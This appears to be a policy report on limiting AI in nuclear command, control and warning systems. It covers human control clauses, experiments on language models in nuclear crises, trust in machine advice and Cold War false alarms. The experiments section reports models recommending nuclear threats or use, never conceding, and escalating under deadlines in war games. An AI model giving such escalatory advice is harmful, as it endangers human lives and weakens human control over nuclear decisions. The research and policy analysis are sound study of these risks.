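Su and colleagues suggest the ban on autonomous nuclear weapons as an early goal because, as far as they know, nobody operates such a system yet. The ban would need to cover vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, since a state could otherwise call its system conventional and keep it. Russia may still object because it is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. If a president orders its launch and the drone then steers itself to the target, Russia could say that a human made the decision. The ban would have to specify whether it covers weapons that steer themselves after a human orders the launch.

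### Which clauses recur

| Clause | Framework, February 2025 | Chicago, July 2025 | Su and colleagues, October 2025 | Rome, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Starting and executing nuclear decisions, and assessing AI inputs | "Meaningful and enhanced" control; two people in any decision | Wider declaration; ban on autonomous nuclear weapons | No automated final decision; "meaningful human control" |
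| Separation of AI from launch | Air gap | No | No | No specific barrier |
| No cyberattacks on command systems | Yes | No | No, but limits on drones that target nuclear infrastructure | Yes |
| More time to decide | No | Yes | No | Yes, with lower alert levels |
| Fail-safe reviews | National audits and research on backups | No | Yes, covering AI faults | Yes |
| Company duties | No | No | Through national rules and contracts | Published principles and liability |
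| Crisis channels | Yes, for AI malfunctions | Yes, among all nuclear-armed states | Yes, for AI incidents | Yes, in general terms |
| Reporting by states | Published doctrines that cover AI | No | National declarations | No |
| Standing body | New agency | No | Existing forums first | Research on new institutions |
| Disarmament | Long-term aim | Long-term aim | No | Negotiations with a deadline |

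Only human control and crisis channels appear in all four drafts. This agreement is less significant than it would be if four separate groups had reached it, because many of the same people were likely to repeat the same ideas. Pugwash helped organise both laureate conferences, and the Chicago assembly was one of the two initiators of the Rome meeting.

The drafts also differ on what human control covers. In Rome, the laureates ruled out only an automated "final decision to launch", which is about as narrow as the sentence Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024. They also called for "meaningful human control" without defining it, although Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) describes the difficulty of defining it as a recurrent theme of the conference. The framework has the broadest version, in which people would control the start and execution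 of every nuclear decision and assess any information AI gives them.

The best definition comes from a response to the Rome text, Nikita Gryazin's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (European Leadership Network, 2026). It sets out minimum conditions: decision-makers must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. A government could turn these into rules, for example by labelling the AI-generated parts of each warning report and assigning a named officer to contest them. Having enough time is the hardest condition to meet, especially for India and Pakistan.

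Both groups of laureates also asked for more decision time. The Chicago group wanted longer to judge whether information is reliable, and the Rome group also called for lower alert levels and a move away from launch on warning. For states that rely on vulnerable silos, giving up launch on warning would be a much larger concession than any promise about software. A panellist at a February 2026 roundtable in Washington said that delay itself can calm a crisis because it leaves room for diplomacy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) contrasts this with the Pentagon's "AI-First" strategy, which is meant to speed up AI adoption.

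Several of the most specific clauses appear in only one draft. The framework would "airgap" the launch command from warning and decision-support systems, so that no network connects them. An officer would read the assessment on one system, and a person would enter the order on another. Neither a false alarm nor a hacker who had broken into the warning software could then reach a launcher directly. The gap would not help if the person believed the false alarm, and the framework acknowledges the danger of misjudgement when a decision must be made within minutes. It therefore also requires a second source of information that is independent of the AI model.

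The Chicago laureates called for a "two-person rule" for any decision to use nuclear weapons. The American rule of that name applies to the crews who carry out a launch, while the president decides alone, so the clause would end the sole authority that presidents have held for decades. However, the laureates asked only that two people be "involved", and a government could argue that an adviser on the conference call is enough.

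Only the Rome Declaration would make AI developers liable. It would do so when their models fail to follow the developers' published principles. This rule covers AI in general, and a company could still sell a model for nuclear planning if its published principles allowed it. The Washington roundtable proposed a more direct rule, that AI companies voluntarily refuse to let their systems have nuclear launch authority.

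The framework and the Rome text both ban cyberattacks on command systems, and the framework's ban also covers crisis channels and deliberate data poisoning. Unusually, the ban limits what a state does to its rivals' systems rather than its own, so a state can benefit from it without revealing anything about its own software. But a government that has planned to blind an enemy's command system in wartime would have to give up that plan, and spying on such a system can look like preparation for an attack.

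### Leaders first or technical talks first

The framework describes two routes to a declaration. Under the top-down route, the P5 leaders issue a short statement that humans have primacy in nuclear decisions and instruct their governments to negotiate the details. Under the bottom-up route, officials in the existing P5 dialogue discuss AI until they have a text for the leaders to sign.

The experts who met in June 2024 thought any agreement would need strong direction from leaders. The subject involves military secrecy, intelligence and technology policy, and few officials would discuss it with a rival without instructions. The experts also thought a joint statement was achievable, because the P5 states had already made similar promises separately or in smaller groups. The framework presents such a statement as a follow-up to the January 2022 statement, in which the P5 leaders committed to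 avoiding nuclear war.

That precedent is also a warning, because Russia invaded Ukraine less than two months later and contacts among the five broke down. The argument for technical talks is that, without them, leaders would endorse undefined terms. Participants in the Washington roundtable observed that policymakers often know too little about current models to write precise rules, and that AI developers know too little about nuclear operations to predict how their systems would behave in them. Many of the June 2024 experts also thought governments should discuss AI together with cyber and space threats, which a short statement could not do.

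A leaders' statement should probably come first, but it should give officials instructions and a deadline for reporting back. Biden and Xi affirmed a principle in 2024 without saying how either country would apply it, and it has not been developed further in the two years since. Technical talks without a mandate have done no better. The P5's official experts had met under a dialogue begun in 2009, but AI in nuclear systems was not on their agenda when the framework appeared.

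### Five states or nine

The framework starts with the P5 and would later extend to all nuclear-armed states. The five already hold a dialogue and share a glossary of nuclear terms, to which they could add terms about AI. Starting with them also postpones the question of whether including India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea would give those states a status that the NPT denies them.

The Chicago laureates addressed their clauses on human control and secure communication lines to all nuclear-armed states. Su and colleagues note that the P5 format excludes some of these states, and single out India and Pakistan as a pair that could use a hotline for AI incidents. Missiles can travel between the two countries within minutes, so they may have the strongest reason to let software judge whether an attack is under way.

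The five nuclear-armed states recognised by the NPT could draft a short text and let the other four join on equal terms from the first day. India has long criticised the NPT for dividing states into two classes, and would be more likely to join if it saw a draft before publication and the text avoided the treaty's term "nuclear-weapon states". If all nine negotiated the text together, North Korea or Israel could delay the rest, and neither has made any known statement on the subject.

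### A declaration or a treaty

In Rome, the laureates called for "an international treaty prohibiting the reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. A treaty binds later governments as well as the one that signs it, while political promises can fade when governments change. In February 2025, the framework questioned whether the 2024 statements would survive new leaders.

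But "reckless" would make a poor legal standard, because no government thinks its own use of AI is reckless and the declaration contains no test for it, such as a maximum error rate or a list of forbidden functions. Gryazin considers the treaty worth pursuing but expects negotiations to take time. In the meantime, he recommends that states share their principles on human control and set up procedures for AI incidents. His model is the Vienna Document, under which European and other states exchange military information and announce large exercises in advance.

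Verification is a further obstacle. The Strategic Foresight Group judged the necessary measures impractical in the short term, and the framework notes that algorithms, unlike missiles, are invisible. Supporters of a treaty can reply that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned weapons without verification. But the Soviet Union joined that convention and secretly ran a large biological weapons programme, so a legally binding agreement would not by itself create trust.

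The United States objects more broadly. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that Washington rejects attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally or govern it globally. He preferred cooperation between sovereign states to bureaucratic management. This counts heavily against the framework's proposed agency, which would recommend standards and testing methods for AI in NC3 and might later become a global governance organisation. It also counts against the Rome Declaration's call for a coordinated slowdown of advanced AI, even though more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders asked the US government two weeks later to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development.

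Some experts also object to a new agency on practical grounds. Participants in the Washington roundtable doubted that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear material, would suit a technology that private companies develop mainly for commercial use. Su and colleagues call a dedicated forum unrealistic while relations among the nuclear powers are so poor.

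The American objection does not rule out a declaration, because a promise about how each state runs its own nuclear forces gives no international body control over AI. The Trump administration has already made such a promise on its own and agreed to an AI dialogue with China. To keep American support, a declaration would probably have to leave out the agency, the slowdown and any general rules for AI companies. States could still negotiate a treaty later, once they had defined the terms and tried them in practice.

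### Whether to tie AI to disarmament

Ruth Mitchell, board chair of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), makes the most direct case for linking a promise of human control to the elimination of nuclear weapons. Mitchell argues in IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that the weapons must be eliminated because AI is already entering nuclear systems and "that process cannot be reversed". The Rome text accordingly demands negotiations on their elimination within a fixed period. A link would also reassure states worried that a promise of human control could make nuclear weapons look acceptable.

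The argument depends on a doubtful premise, since a government can remove a model from a warning system, although this gets harder once the staff who used to do the work have left. Even if Mitchell is right, dismantling more than ten thousand warheads would take many years, during which AI could still contribute to a false alarm, so limits on AI would be necessary either way. The Chicago laureates took this view, calling elimination the only way to end the risk while asking for practical steps now. Gryazin similarly argues that reducing risk is not an alternative to disarmament.

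A declaration could mention disarmament in its preamble without delaying the limits on AI until disarmament happens. The P5 already have a duty under the NPT to negotiate on disarmament in good faith, so repeating that duty would add little to their obligations. A deadline would be a new commitment, and none of the five has shown willingness to accept one.

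## What experiments show about human control

Researchers have studied several ways leaders could lose control over the use of nuclear weapons. Some have measured what language models recommend in a nuclear crisis, and others how soldiers respond to a machine's advice. One team has tested whether a nuclear threat works better when a computer controls the launch.

### What language models recommend

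*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese language models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a nuclear-armed state faces a crisis and the model recommends one of five actions: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear use. The researchers varied which country was making the decision, shuffled the options, and in some versions added that the state's survival was at stake. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers across all 151 scenarios.

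The models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, in 1.9% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended nuclear threats much more often. The combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models.

The inconsistency of the answers matters more for human control than the averages do. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did this on 42% of prompts, so if an adviser had asked it once and passed the answer to a president, asking again could easily have produced the opposite advice. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, however, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

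The advice also depended on the country being advised. Across all the models, nuclear options were recommended 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% of the time for the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different doctrines and the models sometimes cited them, for example China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Still, an adviser could not tell how much of a recommendation came from the facts of the crisis and how much from the model's assumptions about the country. Wording had less effect than the choice of country. Sentences about national survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models.

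These percentages describe choices from a fixed list, so the models could not ask for more information or suggest a private message to the adversary, as a real adviser could. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so their study cannot show whether the models were more or less aggressive than experts would have been. They cite earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues, who found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China war game, but that game had no nuclear options.

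Research on this question began with simpler games. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models lead invented countries and found that most of the models escalated, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. The escalation followed no reliable pattern. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so we can infer little about current systems from their scores.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more elaborate experiment at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

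The study became known for a 95% figure, which AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) repeats as the models having "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". Payne's paper contains two 95% figures, but both count games, not decisions, so one nuclear move in a game of 40 turns is enough. The first is the share of games (20 of 21) in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as raising alert levels or staging a demonstration. The second is the share in which at least one side reached the level that Payne defines as tactical nuclear use. This second figure may overstate actual use, because it includes every action above that level and some of those are threats. Claude described one of them, a "Strategic Nuclear Threat", as staying below actual nuclear use.

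The rates for each model, as a share of its games, were:

| Model | Nuclear signals or higher | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but twice a rule that simulated accidents pushed its nuclear move up to that level.

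The scoring probably explains part of this. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Escalating was therefore often just good play, and it harmed nobody. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Like every model in Jensen's study, it recommended nuclear use there in under 2% of its answers on escalation. The contrast is a good reason not to treat either percentage as a fixed property of the model, although a single answer and a whole game are not directly comparable.

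Two other results from the games matter more for a declaration. First, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The scenarios with deadlines also had different plots, so Payne cannot attribute the whole change to time pressure. Still, a model that seems cautious in a test without a deadline may not stay cautious in a crisis. Second, no model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The closest any model came was returning to the starting position, which happened in about 7% of choices. If such a model drafted options for a president, it might include several ways to escalate but no way to reach a settlement.

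### How people treat a machine's advice

Whether such a list would sway anyone depends on the people reading it. The newest military experiment found algorithm aversion, the reverse of the automation bias that most writing on the subject assumes. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested Israeli military personnel with a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets. There were 2,015 participants across two experiments, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

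*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that the gap in trust disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. This result supports a right to explanations, but the explanations made people more willing to accept the machine's advice, which helps only if the advice is right. A smaller gap in trust does not prove that people got better at spotting bad advice. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

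Researchers can measure errors directly when a task has right and wrong answers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received an opinion, sometimes a wrong one, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated young people in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

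The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These figures understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rate was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, according to the researchers' statistical model. At the cadets' rate, an officer in a warning centre would accept about one in twelve of the AI's mistakes.

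Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because it counts everyone who kept their first answer, and the number of trials suggests that this includes people whose first answer already agreed with the AI. Excessive distrust would still be dangerous in a nuclear crisis. An officer who rejects a model's correct judgement that an alarm is false ends up believing a false alarm, just as if the model had raised it and the officer had trusted the model.

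Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of cases against 4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. This matters for drafting because a label that says only "produced by AI" might change little, while one that says how well the system performed in tests gives people information they can act on.

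The cadets had AI training and did better than the public, but Kahn and colleagues cannot prove that the training was the reason. The task was also far simpler than judging an attack, and it could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine raised no alert.

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. This is especially worrying for nuclear warning, because strategic warning systems have to be almost free of false reports. Their operators could go years without seeing the system fail and would have little practice in doubting it.

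People may trust a machine too much because their military orders them to, as well as because of individual psychology. Early press reports on Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies suspected combatants in Gaza, said that operators had only seconds to review each target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, an operator free of automation bias would still have approved many of the same targets. A rule to protect operators' judgement must therefore also cover the orders they work under.

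### Why a state might automate a nuclear threat, or pretend to

The studies so far concern accidental loss of control. A government might also give up control on purpose, because an opponent may be more likely to believe a threat that a computer, rather than a president, would carry out.

When one nuclear-armed state threatens another that can retaliate, the target has good reason to think the threat is a bluff, because carrying it out would probably destroy both. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because only the other driver can still avoid the crash. A leader can make a similar commitment with a computer programmed to launch if the enemy takes a specified action. The computer would launch whether or not it made sense to, unless it was programmed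 to assess that. The Soviet Perimeter system was a partial precedent, though Moscow built it to guarantee retaliation rather than to win a confrontation.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea on 117 British members of parliament and two samples of the British public, of 800 and about 1,060 people. In its scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian troops there. Vladimir Putin keeps control of the decision to launch in one version, while in the other AI launches automatically once Russian sensors detect NATO's attack. The participants estimated how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons and said whether Britain should join the attack anyway.

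| Sample | Is the automated threat more believable? | Does it make people more willing to back down? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes; strong opposition to attacking rose from 11% to 20% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | Not significantly |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | No; about 39% either way | Yes; support for attacking fell by 9 points |

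The MPs thought the automated threat was no more likely than the other version to lead to nuclear use, but they were more inclined to give in to it. To explain this, Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they expected voters to forgive a retreat from such an unusual threat. They did not test either explanation. Each MP read both versions of the threat, which makes a small sample more useful but may have encouraged some MPs to answer the two differently.

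The effects are modest, and many participants did not change their minds. But the automated threat also did not provoke the backlash the researchers had expected. It made the public no more hostile to Russia and no more supportive of military spending, probably because any nuclear threat had already pushed those opinions close to their limits. A leader who was losing a conventional war could find even a small advantage tempting.

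Such a leader might not need to build an automated system. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a state could claim to have one and get some of the benefit without the risk of an accidental launch. Outsiders could hardly check the claim, since no government would hand over the source code. The two researchers think a threat could work even if its target only suspected that the system existed. Their experiments do not establish this, because every participant was told that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's orders. A real government would have to decide how much to believe, and it might reasonably doubt that any leader would give up so much personal power.

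Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding international agreement against automated launch, which each country would also write into its own law. They admit that verifying compliance would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. A declaration could get round part of this difficulty by covering the threat as well as the system:

> We will not build or activate any system that can launch nuclear weapons without a further human decision. We will not threaten to use such a system or claim to have one.

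A threat works only if the other side hears it, so a state that broke the second sentence would give evidence to at least the threatened country, which could publish it. The sentence also covers bluffs, so other states could object without first finding out whether the system was real. To deal with deliberate ambiguity, each signatory could also declare at regular intervals that it has no such system. A refusal to repeat the declaration would then be a warning sign.

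This clause would make the consequences worse for a leader who gambled on nuclear blackmail, and give other states an agreed basis for the sanctions that Schwartz and Horowitz suggest announcing in advance. It would not stop a leader who had already decided to take that gamble.

### What simulated crises can and cannot establish

One objection to these experiments is that no government plans to let a commercial chatbot run a nuclear crisis. A military would build its own system with classified data and test it for the job. Real leaders would also be afraid, unlike a student looking at pictures of aircraft. AI Frontiers argues that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic dangers.

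Much of this is right. Payne agrees that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions, and says 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the versions they tested, and developers have since released newer models. The figures of 8%, 23% and 95% are therefore not estimates of the chance that a military system would recommend a nuclear threat.

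The objection is weaker as an argument against limits. If results from commercial models do not carry over to a purpose-built system, reassuring results do not carry over either, and a government has to produce its own evidence. The experiments show that it would need to ask a model the same question more than once, because the answer may change, and to include tests under a deadline and in more than one language. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A state could promise to run such tests on any system that contributes to nuclear warning or planning, without identifying the system or publishing the results.

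The evidence on real leaders is thinner. The MPs were only answering a survey, and no participant in any of these studies had to live with the consequences. The Israeli results suggest that high stakes make people more suspicious of machines, but a president with ten minutes left to decide might instead rely on the only source that offers a clear answer. Jensen and colleagues call for studies in which people and models work through realistic scenarios together. Governments could run these in their own exercises, with the staff who would do the job.

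### A working definition of informed human control

The evidence is strong enough to support a clause on how people use AI's advice. Gryazin's minimum conditions for human control are a good basis:

> Anyone who advises on or decides the use of nuclear weapons will know which assessments and options AI has produced and how reliable the AI has been in tests. They will be able to check those assessments and options against evidence the AI did not process, and will have the authority and time to disregard them.

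Each state would turn this into rules for its own staff:

| Condition | Rule inside the command system | How the state could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A label on each AI product gives its error rate in tests and says whether repeated runs agreed | Trace the contents of exercise briefings back to their sources |
| Questioning | A named officer argues against the assessment, using a separate sensor or source | Plant false and true assessments in exercises and count how many staff judge correctly |
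| Authority | Written orders allow staff to disregard AI output without permission from above | Review what happened to staff who did so |
| Time | The state sets a minimum period for questioning | Time each step in unannounced exercises |

The label has to stay with the information as it moves up the chain, or it will not prevent the unattributed analysis that Shanahan describes. Every list of options that AI helps to draft should also include at least one option to wait and one to de-escalate, both written by a person, because the models in Payne's games never made a concession.

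Planted errors are the most important test because they show whether staff can tell good advice from bad. The same exercises should also include correct assessments. Otherwise staff could get a perfect score by rejecting everything, and would learn to distrust a system that might one day correctly indicate that no missiles are coming.

The experiments help least with deciding how much time a president needs to question an AI assessment. No study here suggests a number of minutes. Kahn and colleagues shortened the time limit and hid parts of the aircraft in the same trials, so their results cannot show the effect of the shorter limit alone. Each state would have to find out from its own exercises how much time it needs, and some, such as Pakistan, would probably find that they do not have enough. The clause therefore needs to say that an AI assessment cannot be the only basis for using nuclear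 weapons if there is no time to question it. States that rely on launch on warning would resist this most, since in a real attack it could mean waiting until the first warhead landed.

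## What accidents and near misses imply for limits on AI

False alarms during the Cold War made people believe, for a few minutes at a time, that missiles were on their way, which no experiment can do. The records show what the machines reported and what the staff checked, and some of the repairs that followed could serve as models for limits on AI.

### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from Soviet satellites. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the night. Soviet ground radars could give leaders at most about 15 minutes to respond to an attack. The satellites could extend this to perhaps 30, but the military had connected them to its command system only that year.

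A siren sounded, and the computer reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov later said he and his staff were in shock for 15 seconds. By then the system had automatically alerted the general staff, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000). Petrov expected any American attack to be massive, so five missiles seemed far too few. He also did not fully trust the new satellites, as WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) recounts, and he looked for a computer malfunction. He decided in less than five minutes that the alarm was false, but he was not sure until 23 minutes had passed, by which time the radars should have detected any incoming warheads.

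Forden and colleagues think the cause was sunlight that high clouds reflected toward the satellite when the sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana lined up near the autumn equinox. The designers had chosen the satellite's shallow viewing angle to keep out background light, but that night it let in far more. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite, over the Atlantic, to watch the same missile fields from a different angle.

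Popular accounts probably exaggerate how close Petrov's false alarm came to causing a war. BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) describes retaliation as the protocol and Petrov's decision as a breach of instructions. But several headquarters above Petrov's would also have assessed the alarm, and Soviet forces planned to retaliate after nuclear explosions on their own territory rather than on a warning alone. According to Chatham House, the more realistic danger was a preliminary command, which would have readied the launch chain for an order.

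Petrov's best evidence of a false alarm came from his belief that a nuclear war would start with a large strike, not from the sensors. That belief would have been useless if the fault had shown hundreds of missiles.

### Two American alarms

On 9 November 1979, test software that simulated a full Soviet attack got into NORAD's live displays. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes how a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, then called back to say 2,200. Carter would have had between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, the assistant reported that other warning systems showed no launches.

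*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) points out that the apparent attack showed up at more than one command centre, so it did not look like a local glitch. The centres were all receiving the same false data. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the alarm ended after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) argues that an AI system combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 test data for a real attack, because a realistic test supplies every reading that a real attack would. This holds if the AI receives its data from the contaminated system, but an AI that read the satellites directly could have detected the conflict between their data and the test data, as people did. The source of a model's data therefore matters at least as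 much as the model's accuracy.

The best-documented American alarm came on 3 June 1980. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated it for the Senate, and Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, together with records that the government later declassified, gives this sequence:

- **2:26 a.m.:** A screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Staff called NORAD, which had detected nothing.
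- **About 2 minutes later:** The duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen then cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board.
- **6 minutes:** The screen showed more than 2,000 land-based missiles.
- **12 minutes:** The Pentagon's command centre saw 200 submarine missiles, and its duty officer soon called a conference of the command posts.
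- **About 24 minutes:** The officer called a higher-level conference, although every command post already thought the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater explain this as a way of ending the incident. But the new conference came with its own checklist, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.
- **About 32 minutes:** The conference ended, and Strategic Air Command stood down a minute later.

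The staff had good reason to doubt the warning, because the sensors showed nothing, the missile counts followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. A faulty 46-cent chip had caused the error. NORAD constantly sent a test message to check its lines, in the same format as a real attack report but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending. Three days later, its engineers reproduced the fault while looking for it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

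Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly. Officials from GAO, the audit office of Congress, told a committee in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These assessments are compatible because people recognised the error within minutes, yet the procedures kept running, with humans in the loop throughout.

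### What a second source is worth

Staff are right to doubt a single alarm even when the sensor is excellent, because attacks are so rare. An example with invented numbers shows this. Suppose a warning centre examines a million events, such as flashes of heat, and one of them is a real attack. Its sensor detects 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm for 0.1% of harmless events. It will almost certainly report the attack, but it will also raise about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is

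0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 1,000) ≈ 0.001, or about one in a thousand.

The centre could require confirmation from a second sensor that is just as accurate and fails for unrelated reasons. That sensor would wrongly confirm 0.1% of the 1,000 false alarms, which is one, and would also confirm the real attack. About half of confirmed alarms would therefore be real.

The improvement depends on the sources failing independently. If the same clouds, test software or AI model can fool both, most of the gain disappears:

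| False alarms from the first source that a shared fault passes to the second | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 1% |
| All | 0.1% |

The real figures from the period also show how common harmless events are. From January 1979 to June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences and 147 that evaluated possible threats to North America. Four alarms went on to a higher-level conference, and none was an attack. At that rate, if one event in a million were an attack, an attack would occur about once every four centuries.

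In a crisis, though, an attack is more likely. If one event in a thousand were an attack, a single alarm from the same sensor would be right about half the time, and two independent alarms would be right 99.9% of the time. A sensor cannot measure how likely an attack was before the alarm; that estimate is a political judgement. If software includes the estimate in an overall "probability of attack", the people reading the result should be able to see the estimate and change it.

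A clause on confirmation could therefore read:

> We will treat a warning of nuclear attack as confirmed only when two different kinds of sensor have reported it through separate software. An AI assessment that draws on both sensors will not count as one of the two reports.

Hart and Goldwater called the two-sensor rule a "fundamental and critical" feature of the American system. To preserve it, a state would need to keep two processing chains with different code, training data and maintenance teams. Neither team should see the other's result before reporting its own. An AI model could still combine the feeds for other purposes. Confirmation tests the evidence but does not authorize a launch, since even a doubly confirmed alarm is false half the time in the example.

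### Perimeter and the coded lock

The Soviet Union built Perimeter in the 1980s because it feared that an American strike would kill its leaders. The system would check for conditions such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. If these were met, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

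Soviet planners also drew up plans for a fully automatic version, known as Dead Hand, according to remarks reproduced in Daily Kos (2009) that appear to come from David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the system. They judged that leaving the launch decision to computers was too risky and kept people in the bunker. If this account is right, even a state preparing for the destruction of its government thought automatic launch was too dangerous, which is useful evidence that states could agree to ban it.

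Much less is known about whether the officers were free to refuse or had orders to launch whenever the conditions were met. Either way, a person had to act, so Perimeter would satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop. But an officer cut off from every superior would know little beyond the sensor readings. The system's current state is also unclear. A former chief of staff of the Russian missile forces has said in an interview that Russia modernised it, according to an Interfax report translated in *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*. A declaration could require the officers to have explicit authority to refuse, which Russia could accept without giving up the system.

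Permissive action links, the electronic locks on most US nuclear weapons, are an earlier example of a technical limit on nuclear use. Crews do not normally hold the codes that unlock the weapons. President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because allied troops might have seized or used those weapons without permission. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes are entered. The United States introduced the locks without a treaty and has explained the principle publicly without revealing any codes.

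The locks spread slowly because they could also stop a weapon from working when a president wanted to use it. The Pentagon did not call for coded controls on all US nuclear systems, including submarines, until a 1994 review, which set a deadline of 1997. A lock only checks whether the code is correct, so it would not stop a launch that the president ordered because of a faulty chip. Limits on AI therefore have to apply earlier in the chain.

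### Firebreaks a state could build

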